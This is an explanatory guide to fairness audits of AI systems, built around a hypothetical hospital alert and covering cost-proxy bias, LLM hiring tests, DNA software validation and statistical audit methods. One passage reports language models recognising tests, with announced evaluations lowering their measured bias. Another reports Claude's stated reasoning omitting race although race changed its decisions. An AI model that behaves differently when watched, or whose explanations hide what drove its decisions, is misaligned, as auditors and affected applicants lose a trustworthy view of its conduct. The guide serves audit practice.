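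Both results can be true because Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues mention possible reasons, including poor transport, work and childcare demands, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and distrust of the health system. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate the needs of people who get less care than their illness requires.

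A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients automatically selected for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models that differed only in their target. They used two-thirds of the data for training and measured the results on the remaining third. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

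| Target of the model | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. But the selected patients accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. None of the models came near the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual later health, which no model has in advance.

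The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished their analysis. Its staff repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new target was experimental, and the researchers hoped to turn it into a future version of the product.

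This evidence is unusually strong because the finding was replicated nationally. The count of chronic conditions is imperfect, since patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But missed diagnoses would probably hide illness among Black patients and make the measured gap too small. An auditor who checked the algorithm only against cost, its own target, would have passed it.

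### Correct results

The reported figures can be wrong even when patients were treated fairly. Suppose the data scientists' script left out all patients transferred to another hospital. With these patients included, the alert's sensitivity is 78% for patients who need an interpreter and 81% for the rest. The alert still meets its criterion, but the board had the wrong numbers, and the same script could hide a real failure next year.

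Auditors would find this error by writing their own calculation from the raw records instead of rerunning the script. They also need the version history, because they can learn little from a March test about a model retrained in June. Verma and colleagues call a system auditable if its documentation, data and logs allow an independent check, even when nobody can explain how the model reaches its answers. However, developers working on several projects at once often regard such documentation as optional.

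Some correct results depend heavily on the test's setup, especially for language models. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) identifies ten interchangeable ways to display the answer choices in a fairness test. The choice among them is arbitrary but affects the score, so an auditor should ask to see the results under several formats.

### Hiring tests that changed with the context

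A model can also pass a simplified test and fail a more realistic one. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants. It varied the demographic signals in otherwise identical applications, for example by giving the same résumé a name more common among Black or White Americans. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination.

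In the simple version of the test, these instructions reduced the measured bias to almost nothing. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points between the interview rates of Black and White applicants. The gap for Mistral Small, a model with downloadable weights, grew from 2 to 11 points. The paper's headline figure is a gap of up to 12 points, but some combinations of model, context and instruction produced gaps of up to 15.

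Every gap that appeared favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, so an auditor testing only for disadvantage to Black or female applicants would have missed it. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but the gaps remained about as large after they removed it.

Small changes to the instructions had effects that were hard to predict. The racial gap in the commercial models disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the decision, then returned when they added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. The written reasoning did not help detect bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Auditors should not accept a model's neutral explanation as evidence that it ignored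 race.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal activity. They located the patterns that correspond to race and gender and set them to a neutral midpoint, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tried. But this requires access to a model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model normally doesn't have.

The experiments still simplified real hiring. They mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, compared only two racial groups and two genders, and used models that developers have since replaced. They show that finding no bias in a simple test may not hold under other conditions, but an employer cannot use them to estimate how large the gap is in its own process.

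Experiments that change names can also underestimate discrimination, because testers can change few other aspects of a person's identity as easily (Kusner and Loftus, 2020, *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*). For example, when Karvonen and Marks used anonymised résumés, membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college was enough to shift the models' decisions.

Recent models also show more signs of recognising a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the newest model in each commercial family tested was the best at telling test transcripts from real use. This could distort a fairness audit. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), a note announcing an evaluation greatly reduced the models' measured bias. Auditors can partly avoid the problem by examining decisions the system has already made about real applicants.

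### Safeguards that work in practice

Suppose the clinical safety office reviews the alert's sensitivity by language every month. In April, an update to the record software breaks the calculation, and the dashboard keeps showing March's figures. The alert happens to perform well all year, so no patient suffers and management's report is accurate. But if the alert had begun to miss patients who need an interpreter, nobody would have known. The auditors could test this control by feeding the monitoring program a month of invented data with a 15-point gap in sensitivity and seeing who responds.

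Auditors can also test human judgement, which organisations often name as a safeguard. In the health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors helped decide who enrolled, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have produced 26.9%. The doctors' judgement corrected at most a small part of the bias.

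### DNA audits that met a standard and missed its purpose

A written audit standard does not guarantee that anyone tests the safeguards. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026) studied how American crime laboratories check probabilistic genotyping software, which analyses complex DNA samples such as mixtures from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio, a number that a jury may hear. It compares how probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable it is if the suspect did not. Before running the software, an analyst must enter several judgements, including an estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample.

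The 2020 standard ASB 018 sets requirements for the tests a laboratory must complete before using the software in criminal cases. Laboratories call these tests internal validation, but Jin and colleagues treat them as audits. The main purpose of the tests is to establish which types of sample the software can analyze reliably enough. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

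The researchers collected five public reports from four laboratories, all on a program called STRmix. They listed every action the standard requires and looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy it. On this reading, all five audits complied. The researchers then compared the reports with the standard's aims and found that the audits fell short at every stage.

For example, two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors when they measured its error rates, although an analyst in a real case has to estimate it. In one New York audit that used estimates, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples. The audit's report accepted some errors on the assumption that a trained analyst would notice and correct them, but nobody had tested that assumption.

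The laboratories also generally did not define acceptable performance in advance. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly linked up to 1.3% of non-contributors to a sample and missed up to 16% of true contributors, and the report concluded that it had performed as expected. Three reports did not indicate that the laboratory had deliberately included mixtures of DNA from relatives, which are common in casework and more likely to produce false matches. New York's earlier report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". None of the five reports used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample.

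Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the standard's wording, which requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors. A laboratory can do both without measuring how the wrong estimates affect accuracy. A hospital policy that staff shall "consider" language needs has the same weakness, because one line in the minutes would satisfy it. An auditor could check much more if the policy required the safety office to calculate sensitivity by language each month and report any gap above 5 points to the medical director.

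The study shows that an audit can comply with this standard without achieving its purpose, but it cannot show how often this happens. STRmix's developers say that 91 American laboratories use it, but the public collection the researchers searched had only five reports. Three of these were older than the standard, and only one claimed to comply with it. The researchers also deliberately chose the most permissive reading of each requirement, so an official assessor might have failed some of the audits. Two of the researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software.

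### From the software to the bedside

Management calculated its 2027 figures by rerunning the software on stored records, which were complete by then. On the ward, nurses may have written their notes about some patients hours late, after an interpreter had visited, so the live alert would have scored those patients without the notes. The log of pages might show that the alert caught only 132 of the 200 deteriorating patients in this group, or 66%, even though the rerun correctly gives 80%. This could happen even with working safeguards, because the monthly review could flag the gap in February and the repair could still take until the autumn.

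The auditors should therefore start with the pages that the alert actually sent. After a page, the team still has to arrive, understand the patient and choose the right treatment, and patients who need an interpreter may be slightly less likely than others to get through each step. The invented figures below show how these small differences add up. Each percentage is a share of the patients who got through the previous step.

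| Step | Patients who need an interpreter | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| The alert pages the team in time | 76% | 80% |
| The team arrives within 15 minutes | 86% | 90% |
| The team gives the right treatment | 91% | 95% |
| All three steps succeed | 59.5% | 68.4% |

Three separate audits, each with a 5-point tolerance, would pass every step, but the gap for the whole process is 8.9 points, or about 18 of the 200 patients. An audit of the software alone can also make the gap look larger than it is, because nurses who know that the alert is weak for these patients may watch them more closely and call the team themselves.

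The aerospace industry has long had dedicated audits of how parts work together, on the principle that finding faults in a whole system requires testing the whole system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) illustrates the danger of such faults with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and the pilots lacked the training to counter the errors it caused. Testing the software alone could not have revealed the gap in their training.

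Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 publications on AI audits that look beyond a single component. They distinguish three places where problems can arise, and the hospital could have all of them:

- **Between parts of one system:** the connection between the patient record and the alert might cut off long nursing notes.
- **Between the system and the workplace:** when two pages arrive together, the team might go first to the patient it can talk to.
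- **Between two AI systems:** a language model that summarises notes for the alert might leave out a patient's hesitant description of pain.

Audits of full AI systems, rather than of models alone, are still uncommon. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of the measures proposed for responsible AI assess the model and only 3% assess the full system. About two-thirds of the publications in their own review propose an audit method without applying an existing one, and only 6.9% examine who has the authority to overrule the system. One audit was presented as an evaluation of melanoma classification systems but measured only model performance. The review's literature search ended in late 2024, so it leaves out more recent work.

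At the hospital, auditors could follow a sample of patients from both language groups from the first abnormal reading to treatment. The sample should include patients for whom no page went out. Davis and colleagues describe a radiology audit in which a radiologist and a data scientist together read every case the AI got wrong. A doctor and an interpreter could do the same with the cases the alert missed. This takes longer than calculating sensitivity, and auditors would still need the component tests to find which step caused any gap in care between the groups.

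### Justice, legality and future conditions

If all five claims hold, the hospital set a suitable objective and met it, but the alert may still be part of an unjust system. Patients who need an interpreter still deteriorate at twice the rate of other patients, and equal sensitivity does not change that. The audit also does not show whether spending the money on interpreters would have helped them more. Kusner and Loftus argue that some problems are unsuitable for algorithms altogether, and that more accurate predictive policing, for example, would not resolve many of the ethical objections to it. Auditors can raise such questions with the board, but they cannot answer them by testing the alert.

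The audit also cannot establish that the system is lawful in every respect, because the auditors can report only on the legal duties they examined. The alert could meet its sensitivity target even if the hospital had broken privacy law when it collected the training data. A court could also judge the alert by a measure that nobody had audited, or disagree with the auditors about what the law requires.

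A good result in 2027 also does not mean that the alert will be fair in 2028. Evidence from hiring shows that bias can change when a supplier replaces a model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on the same screening task, with 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants who differed only in their names. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured applicants with distinctively White names by 2.12 percentage points. The company's GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured those with distinctively Black names by 0.61 points, and its GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, had no significant gap. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White applicants, and one from Meta favoured Black applicants by 3.01 points.

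Gao and colleagues included only one model from 2023, so they cannot say much about that generation as a whole. But an employer that audited one of these models and then upgraded would have an audit result for a model it no longer used. The hospital's auditors can guard against this by stating in their conclusion which software version, wards and dates the audit covered, and by listing the changes that require a new test. For the alert, these would include a retrained model, new record software, and any change in how clerks record that a patient needs an interpreter.

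## How much statistical evidence a fairness finding needs

Suppose the hospital audits the alert again a year later and finds that it caught 640 of the 800 deteriorating patients in group A and 150 of the 200 in group B, the patients who need an interpreter. Its sensitivity was 80% for group A and 75% for group B. The criterion allows a gap of 5 points, so the alert passes, but it would have failed if it had missed one more patient in group B.

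As a record of that year, the count is exact. But the board also wants to know how well the alert will serve future patients, and for that purpose the gap is only an estimate. With the same software and staff, a slightly different set of people would have fallen ill, and the alert might have caught 144 or 157 of the 200. A confidence interval shows how much difference such chance variation could make:

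1. For each group, multiply the share caught by the share missed and divide by the number of deteriorating patients. This gives 0.8 × 0.2/800 = 0.0002 for group A and 0.75 × 0.25/200 = 0.00094 for group B.
2. Add the two and take the square root. The result is the standard error, here 0.034 or 3.4 points, which is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured gap. The 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to 11.6 points.

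If the hospital could repeat the year many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. This interval includes zero, so the alert may work equally well for both groups. It also includes a gap of 11 points, which would mean about 22 extra missed patients a year in group B. More data on group A would barely narrow the interval, because group B accounts for over 80% of the uncertainty.

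### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Management could truthfully report that the audit found no statistically significant difference. In a standard significance test, auditors assume that the groups are equal and reject this assumption only if it would make a gap at least as large as the measured one improbable, usually with a probability below 5%. Here the probability is about 14%.

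This result means little without the test's power, the probability that it detects a true gap of a given size. With 800 and 200 patients, the test would detect a gap of 10 points about 80% of the time, but a gap of 5 points only about 32% of the time. A smaller hospital might have only 20 deteriorating patients in group B and catch 13 of them. Compared with the same group A, its gap would be 15 points and still not significant, so a hospital with less data is more likely to pass this test despite a true gap.

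A **non-inferiority test** reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the alert is at least 5 points worse for group B unless the hospital's data contradict this. In a one-sided 5% test, the hospital passes only if the measured gap plus 1.645 standard errors is below 5 points. Here the sum is about 10.5 points, so it does not pass. An **equivalence test** also requires the hospital to show that the alert is not 5 or more points worse for group A. The criterion's wording, "within 5 percentage points", literally calls for an equivalence test, but the hospital's promise was about patients who need an interpreter, so a non-inferiority test is the closer match.

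This kind of proof takes many patients. Suppose the true sensitivity is 80% in both groups and the hospital wants an 80% chance of passing. The number of deteriorating patients it needs in each group is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.05² ≈ 790

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Group B would take almost four years to reach 790 patients. Because group A is four times as large, the hospital could get the same power from about 495 patients in group B and 1,980 in group A, which would take two and a half years. With one year of data, a perfectly fair alert would pass only about 47% of the time.

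Calling an alert unfair because it failed such a test would be harsh, and hospitals might respond by widening the margin or leaving small groups out of their criteria. Three verdicts work better than two. The alert meets the criterion if the upper end of the interval is below 5 points and breaches it if the lower end is above 5. Otherwise the question is unresolved. With the 1.645 multiplier, this year's interval runs from −0.5 to 10.5, so the verdict is unresolved. The original alert had a gap of 15 points and a lower end of about 9, so it clearly breached the criterion. The hospital should write this rule into the criterion before the year begins, along with the criterion's other parts.

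### Small and intersecting groups

Patients in Group B speak many languages, and the alert could work well for speakers of most of them while failing elderly women who speak one of the rarer ones. Auditors who look for such problems soon have too few patients to assess. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that the sample size that matters for a gap in sensitivity is the number of true cases in the smaller group. Group B has 1,000 patients, but only the 200 who deteriorated count, and perhaps five of those are elderly women who speak a particular language.

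Below a certain size, a group can show only extreme failures. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for selection rates. The same idea works for the alert. Suppose its usual miss rate is 20% and the auditors use a one-sided 5% test of whether a group's rate is higher:

| Deteriorating patients in the group | Misses needed for a significant result | Share missed |
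|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 50 | 16 | 32% |

Ferrara calls the area below this limit a "no-power zone". In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a planted 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and about 95% when it had 120.

Roy and colleagues note that a clean audit result can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditors examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and that the report looks the same in each case. They tested a tool for finding the cause of a disparity on synthetic patient data. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly, but when they gave it the wrong features, it identified none of 48 cases and gave no warning.

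*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends that auditors treat such groups as unresolved and report the raw gap, the number of people, the interval and the smallest gap the data could reliably detect. For group B as a whole, the smallest detectable gap is about 10 points. Auditors can collect more data or combine similar groups, although combining languages may hide the one with the problem. They can also use evidence that isn't statistical. For example, if the software cannot read notes dictated by an interpreter, that is a finding even if only three patients were affected.

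### Many comparisons at once

Suppose the auditors compare 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the comparisons are independent and the alert is fair to everyone, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so the auditors test each group at 0.25%. This limits false alarms but makes real gaps harder to find.

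Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, separate two tasks that auditors often combine: **certifying** a group, which means concluding that the system performs adequately for it, and **flagging** a group, which means concluding that the system harms it by more than a stated tolerance. They regard a false certificate as worse than a false flag, so they use a stricter standard for certificates. They limit the chance of even one false certificate across all groups, for example to 5%, but for flags they limit only the expected share that are false, for example to 10%.

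Their method uses the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the audit records, with replacement, and recalculates every group's gap in each. The largest discrepancies across these samples show how far chance could move the results, and the auditor widens the bounds for all groups accordingly. The method accounts for overlap between groups, so it is less conservative than Bonferroni. It needs the system's predictions and the real outcomes for people outside the training data, but no access to the model.

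Cherian and Candès applied it to the COMPAS reoffending scores of 6,781 people. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. The method flagged nearly every group under 25, including young Black defendants, so the problem ProPublica had described by race was also one of age. They also found that precision, the measure the developer had defended, was lower than average for women, particularly those under 25, which a comparison by race alone would not have revealed.

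Certificates still need a lot of data. In one simulation, the method certified about 15% of the groups that should have been certified with 100 records, and 71% with 1,600. A hospital that wants to certify 20 language groups will probably succeed only with the largest.

### Repeated checks on a live system

The clinical safety office checks the alert every month, which creates another multiple comparisons problem. If it tests each month's new patients at the 5% level, a fair alert has a 46% chance of being wrongly flagged as unfair at least once in a year. Statisticians use the term "peeking" for testing repeatedly and stopping as soon as the result is significant.

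Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that remains valid however often auditors look. For the alert, it could work like this:

1. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the alert's sensitivity is more than 5 points lower for group B.
2. Each round uses one new deteriorating patient from each group. The gambler's money changes by a factor of 1 + λ × (A − B − 0.05). A and B are 1 if the alert caught that group's patient and 0 if it did not. The stake λ may depend on earlier rounds but not on the current one.
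3. With a stake of 0.2, the gambler gains 19% if the alert catches only the patient from group A and loses 21% if it catches only the one from group B. If the two patients have the same result, the gambler loses 1%.
4. If the money ever reaches $20, the auditors conclude that the gap is larger than 5 points.

When the true gap is 5 points or less, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%, so the safety office can check the results every day. The office can also keep the test running when the population or the model changes.

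In tests on credit, census and insurance data, the betting method usually detected unfairness sooner than repeated conventional tests with a correction for peeking. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends the approach to many streams of data at once, such as one for each ward.

The method is still slow when patients are few. The expected wait grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap's excess over the tolerance, so halving the excess roughly quadruples the wait. Even with the best constant stake, the test would need about 220 pairs of patients on average to detect the original alert's 15-point gap, and Group B would take just over a year to supply enough patients. The hospital should therefore investigate a cluster of missed patients immediately rather than wait for the test's result.

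### Patients whose group nobody recorded

So far, the audit has included only patients whose language needs were on record. Suppose another 50 patients with no such record deteriorated, and the alert caught 20 of them. The auditors do not know how many of these patients belong to each group, but they can calculate the extreme cases.

The gap is largest if all 20 caught patients belong to group A and all 30 missed patients belong to group B:

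(640 + 20)/(800 + 20) − 150/(200 + 30) = 80.5% − 65.2% = 15.3 points

It is smallest if the missed patients belong to group A and the caught ones to group B:

640/(800 + 30) − (150 + 20)/(200 + 20) = 77.1% − 77.3% = −0.2 points

Fewer than 5% of the records lack a group, yet the gap could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 15.3 points. Adding a 95% margin for chance variation at each end widens this range to roughly −6 to 22. The hospital would get a gap of 4.8 points, and meet its criterion, if it assumed that the 50 patients with no recorded group divide between the groups like everyone else, with the same share caught in each. But the alert caught only 40% of these patients, so they clearly differ from the rest. Some may have arrived too ill to answer questions.

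The best remedy is to find the missing information. The auditors could check interpreter bookings, ask the wards or phone the families. Each patient they place in a group narrows the range. They should report the range alongside the main result, and treat the missing records as a finding about the hospital's controls.

### Guessing a person's group from a name and address

Lenders and insurers often have no group data at all, so they estimate it. The best-known method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

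P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and that an area is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black people in the country and 1 in every 10,000 white people. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the estimated probability that a person with this surname who lives in the area is Black is 1.2/1.9, or 63%. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each racial group, which is wrong when relatives live near each other.

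The US consumer finance regulator used BISG in its car loan case against Ally Bank, which ended in a $98 million settlement. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) later showed that estimates from such methods can overstate or understate a gap.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured the errors on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, who state their race when they register. They used a version of BISG that also relies on first names. Of the 433,825 voters who described themselves as Black, the method labelled 140,072 (32%) as white.

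They then matched the voters with average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Misclassifying voters would by itself have reduced this gap to $1.71, since each inferred group contains members of the others. But the gap by inferred race was $3.42, because the method's mistakes and the premiums both depend on where people live. The study may exaggerate the effect of location, as it used postcode averages rather than individual prices, but it shows that auditors cannot assume that inferred groups understate a gap.

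*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that estimates based on applicants' addresses generally cannot identify the gap in approval rates between racial groups, even with unlimited data. The auditor has one set of records with decisions and addresses, and another with race and addresses, but cannot link the individuals. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in an area where 30% of applicants are Black. It might have approved all the Black applicants or none of them. If it approves 95% of applicants in an area where 90% are Black, it must have approved at least 94% of the Black applicants. The auditor can combine such limits across areas to find the full range of gaps that fit the data.

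Kallus and colleagues calculated these ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income to predict race. The ranges were wide and included zero, so the data could not show whether there was a gap. Their results were more precise for an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, because some genetic markers predict both race and the right dose. The range was narrow enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm recommended one less often for Asian patients than for others.

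This approach would suit the hospital poorly, and asking patients is better. Many people with foreign surnames speak the main language perfectly, and the approach would miss deaf patients who need a sign-language interpreter.

### Privacy and the legal routes to group data

People have good reasons to withhold information such as their race. Kallus and colleagues cite research finding that patients hesitate to state their race because they fear discrimination. A lender that does not know an applicant's race also cannot deliberately use it, but its compliance staff then cannot check whether its software discriminates indirectly.

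US law resolves this conflict differently for different products. As Xin and colleagues explain, lenders must collect and report race and ethnicity for mortgages but generally may not collect them for other credit, such as car loans. In insurance, New York's guidance and Colorado's draft testing rules anticipate that insurers may infer a person's group with accepted statistical methods. EU data protection law allows the use of data on ethnic origin and health only in listed cases. The EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough and they follow strict safeguards.

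The hospital can more easily record who needs an interpreter because it needs that information to treat them. It should tell patients that it also uses the record to check the quality of care, and get legal advice on that second use. Auditors can work with coded groups instead of names. They should avoid publishing results for very small groups, since a table showing three patients who speak a rare language might identify them.

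### What auditors should recompute

When auditors recalculate management's percentages from the raw records, they should also recalculate the statistical intervals and ranges. To do so, they need the number of deteriorating patients in each group, the number of those the alert caught, and the number of deteriorating patients with no recorded group.

Auditors should also draw their own sample. Suppose the product team supplies only the group B patients with complete notes, perhaps because these are easier to analyse. The alert caught 138 of these 160 patients, or 86%, but only 12 of the 40 with sparse notes. Its sensitivity across all 200 is 75%, yet the team's sample would make it look better for group B than for group A. A larger sample of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Chugg and colleagues show how to correct for unequal sampling by giving more weight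 to people who were less likely to be included, but this requires a known or well-estimated chance of selection for everyone. The correction fails if patients with sparse notes had no chance of selection, because the sample contains none of them to reweight.

The auditors could also rerun a sample of records through the software to see whether the scores match. Small differences need not be suspicious. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept models, records and thresholds fixed and changed only how computers rounded numbers. With standard 32-bit arithmetic, a small language model matched a more precise reference on all 204,204 decisions.

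Lower-precision number formats had a larger effect. In an 8-bit format, a larger model selected 54% of people, compared with 45% for the reference version. Its gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, so it passed a 5-point test that the reference version had failed. But wherever a change of settings reversed a pass or fail at the original thresholds, the confidence interval already included the limit, so an auditor who treated such cases as unresolved would not have been misled. The audit report should still state which hardware and number format the live system uses.

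### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Much of the debate about AI audits concerns how much access auditors should have to a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November, tested how much this access helps compared with more data or computing power. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, with fairness gaps of different sizes, then trained neural networks to act as auditors and estimate those gaps. Each auditor could send a classifier between 4 and 100 queries. Some auditors received only the classifier's decisions, while others also received its internal calculations.

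More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditor network was large enough to use them. A larger network reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap in selection rates is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can see without internal access.

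Access to the model's internal calculations mattered far more when the developer might be cheating. In a second experiment, some of the answers auditors received belonged to a different query. Auditors who saw only the decisions did no better than chance at spotting these substitutions, however much data they had. Detection improved as auditors saw more of the internal calculations.

The classifiers in these experiments had only five inputs each, so the figures do not transfer directly to a hospital. The experiments' auditors could also get more data by sending more queries. The alert's auditors can rerun the software as often as they like, but measuring a gap in sensitivity requires patients who deteriorated, and group B has only 200 of those a year. They could increase that number by pooling records with other hospitals that use the same alert, if the hospitals define deterioration and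 language need in the same way.

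## Setting up the audit function and carrying out an audit

The checks described so far need people with the time, the skills and the right to see patient records. An organisation settles most of this before any audit starts, when it writes the audit function's mandate, hires auditors and decides what they may examine. The fullest advice on these choices comes from Schuett and from Gomez and colleagues, who wrote for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Their main concern is catastrophic risk, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon or stealing the model itself. A hospital auditing for fairness can also use their advice on organising an audit function, but it needs to adapt what they recommend on secrecy, timing and which risks to put first.

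Schuett expects an audit function not only to inform the board but also to find weak risk management before anyone gets hurt, reassure outsiders, and give worried employees someone to approach. The last benefit could matter a great deal for fairness, because an interpreter may notice, long before the statistics show it, that the rapid-response team keeps arriving late for certain patients.

Schuett cites a survey of 51 experts in which 86% agreed that developers of advanced AI should have an internal audit team. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but Schuett found no such studies of AI and calls the benefits somewhat speculative. Audits also cost money and delay decisions, and their value depends on whether the auditors are able and willing to find problems.

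### A written mandate

Internal auditors call their written mandate a charter. It sets out the function's responsibilities, scope, authority and reporting lines. Schuett advises against limiting the scope to particular kinds of risk, and suggests that auditors enforce their access by reporting any refusal to the board. The hospital's charter might include this passage:

> The internal audit function gives the board independent assurance on whether the hospital's AI systems meet their fairness objectives and whether the controls on those systems work. It may examine any system that influences decisions about patients or staff, including those the hospital buys. Its auditors may see all relevant records, software, logs and correspondence, and may interview any employee. The head of internal audit reports to the audit committee and tells it within five working days if anyone refuses a request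 for access.

Naming fairness in the audit charter settles in advance that a performance gap between language groups is a risk to the hospital. A broad charter would cover fairness without naming it, but auditors might then have to argue the point with a manager, who could reply that overall sensitivity is on target and nobody has sued. Naming fairness does not protect auditors from managers who influence their budgets or careers, which is a separate problem of independence.

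### Choosing what to audit

Auditors need a list of the organisation's AI systems before they can choose which ones to audit. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models, according to the Federal Reserve, but other organisations may struggle to agree on what belongs in one. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes such a disagreement at the drug company AstraZeneca. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used for years.

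AstraZeneca used examples instead of a definition to show which systems its rules covered. The rules applied to an automated test that sorted patients into the arms of a clinical trial, but not to a routine statistical test during data analysis. The examples helped employees decide whether the rules applied to their own work, but did not produce an inventory of systems. The auditors therefore depended on the business units to pick projects for close review, and a unit could have chosen not to mention a troublesome system.

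Some systems will be missing from any official list. The accountancy institute ICAEW advises auditors to look for unofficial use of AI tools by staff (*How IA should approach providing assurance over AI*, 2026). At the hospital, a doctor might paste notes into a chatbot to decide which patients to see first. Auditors could compare the official list with software invoices and network logs, and ask ward staff which AI tools they actually use.

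Gomez and colleagues recommend choosing audits by risk instead of visiting every department. The auditors rate each risk by likelihood and impact, trace the steps that lead to harm, and identify the controls that should interrupt them. For the alert, one such sequence begins when a clerk fails to record that a patient needs an interpreter. The nursing notes stay short, the software computes a low score, and nobody comes to the patient. The admission record is a good place to start, because a wrong entry there also distorts the monthly measurement of sensitivity by language.

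Auditors have to choose which systems to audit because audits take a long time. In Gomez and colleagues' example plan, each audit takes 80 to 100 days of work. Two auditors with about 200 working days each could complete four or five a year. If the hospital has 20 AI systems and the auditors rotate through them equally, they would reach each one only every four or five years.

But ranking by risk can work against small groups. If the hospital measures impact by the number of people affected, a booking fault that delays 5,000 appointments by a day may outrank an alert that misses thirty more patients who need an interpreter than it should. This matters less for the catastrophes Gomez and colleagues have in mind, which would harm very large numbers of people. For fairness, the hospital should also rate each risk by its effect on the worst-affected group.

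Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. For the alert, a model-level audit would examine the software's scores, a system-level audit would examine the logs, monitoring and response around it, and a governance-level audit would examine who approved it and what information they relied on. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid the longest. But decisions can look orderly on paper while the controls fail. The credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it left known weaknesses unrepaired, and attackers exploited them.

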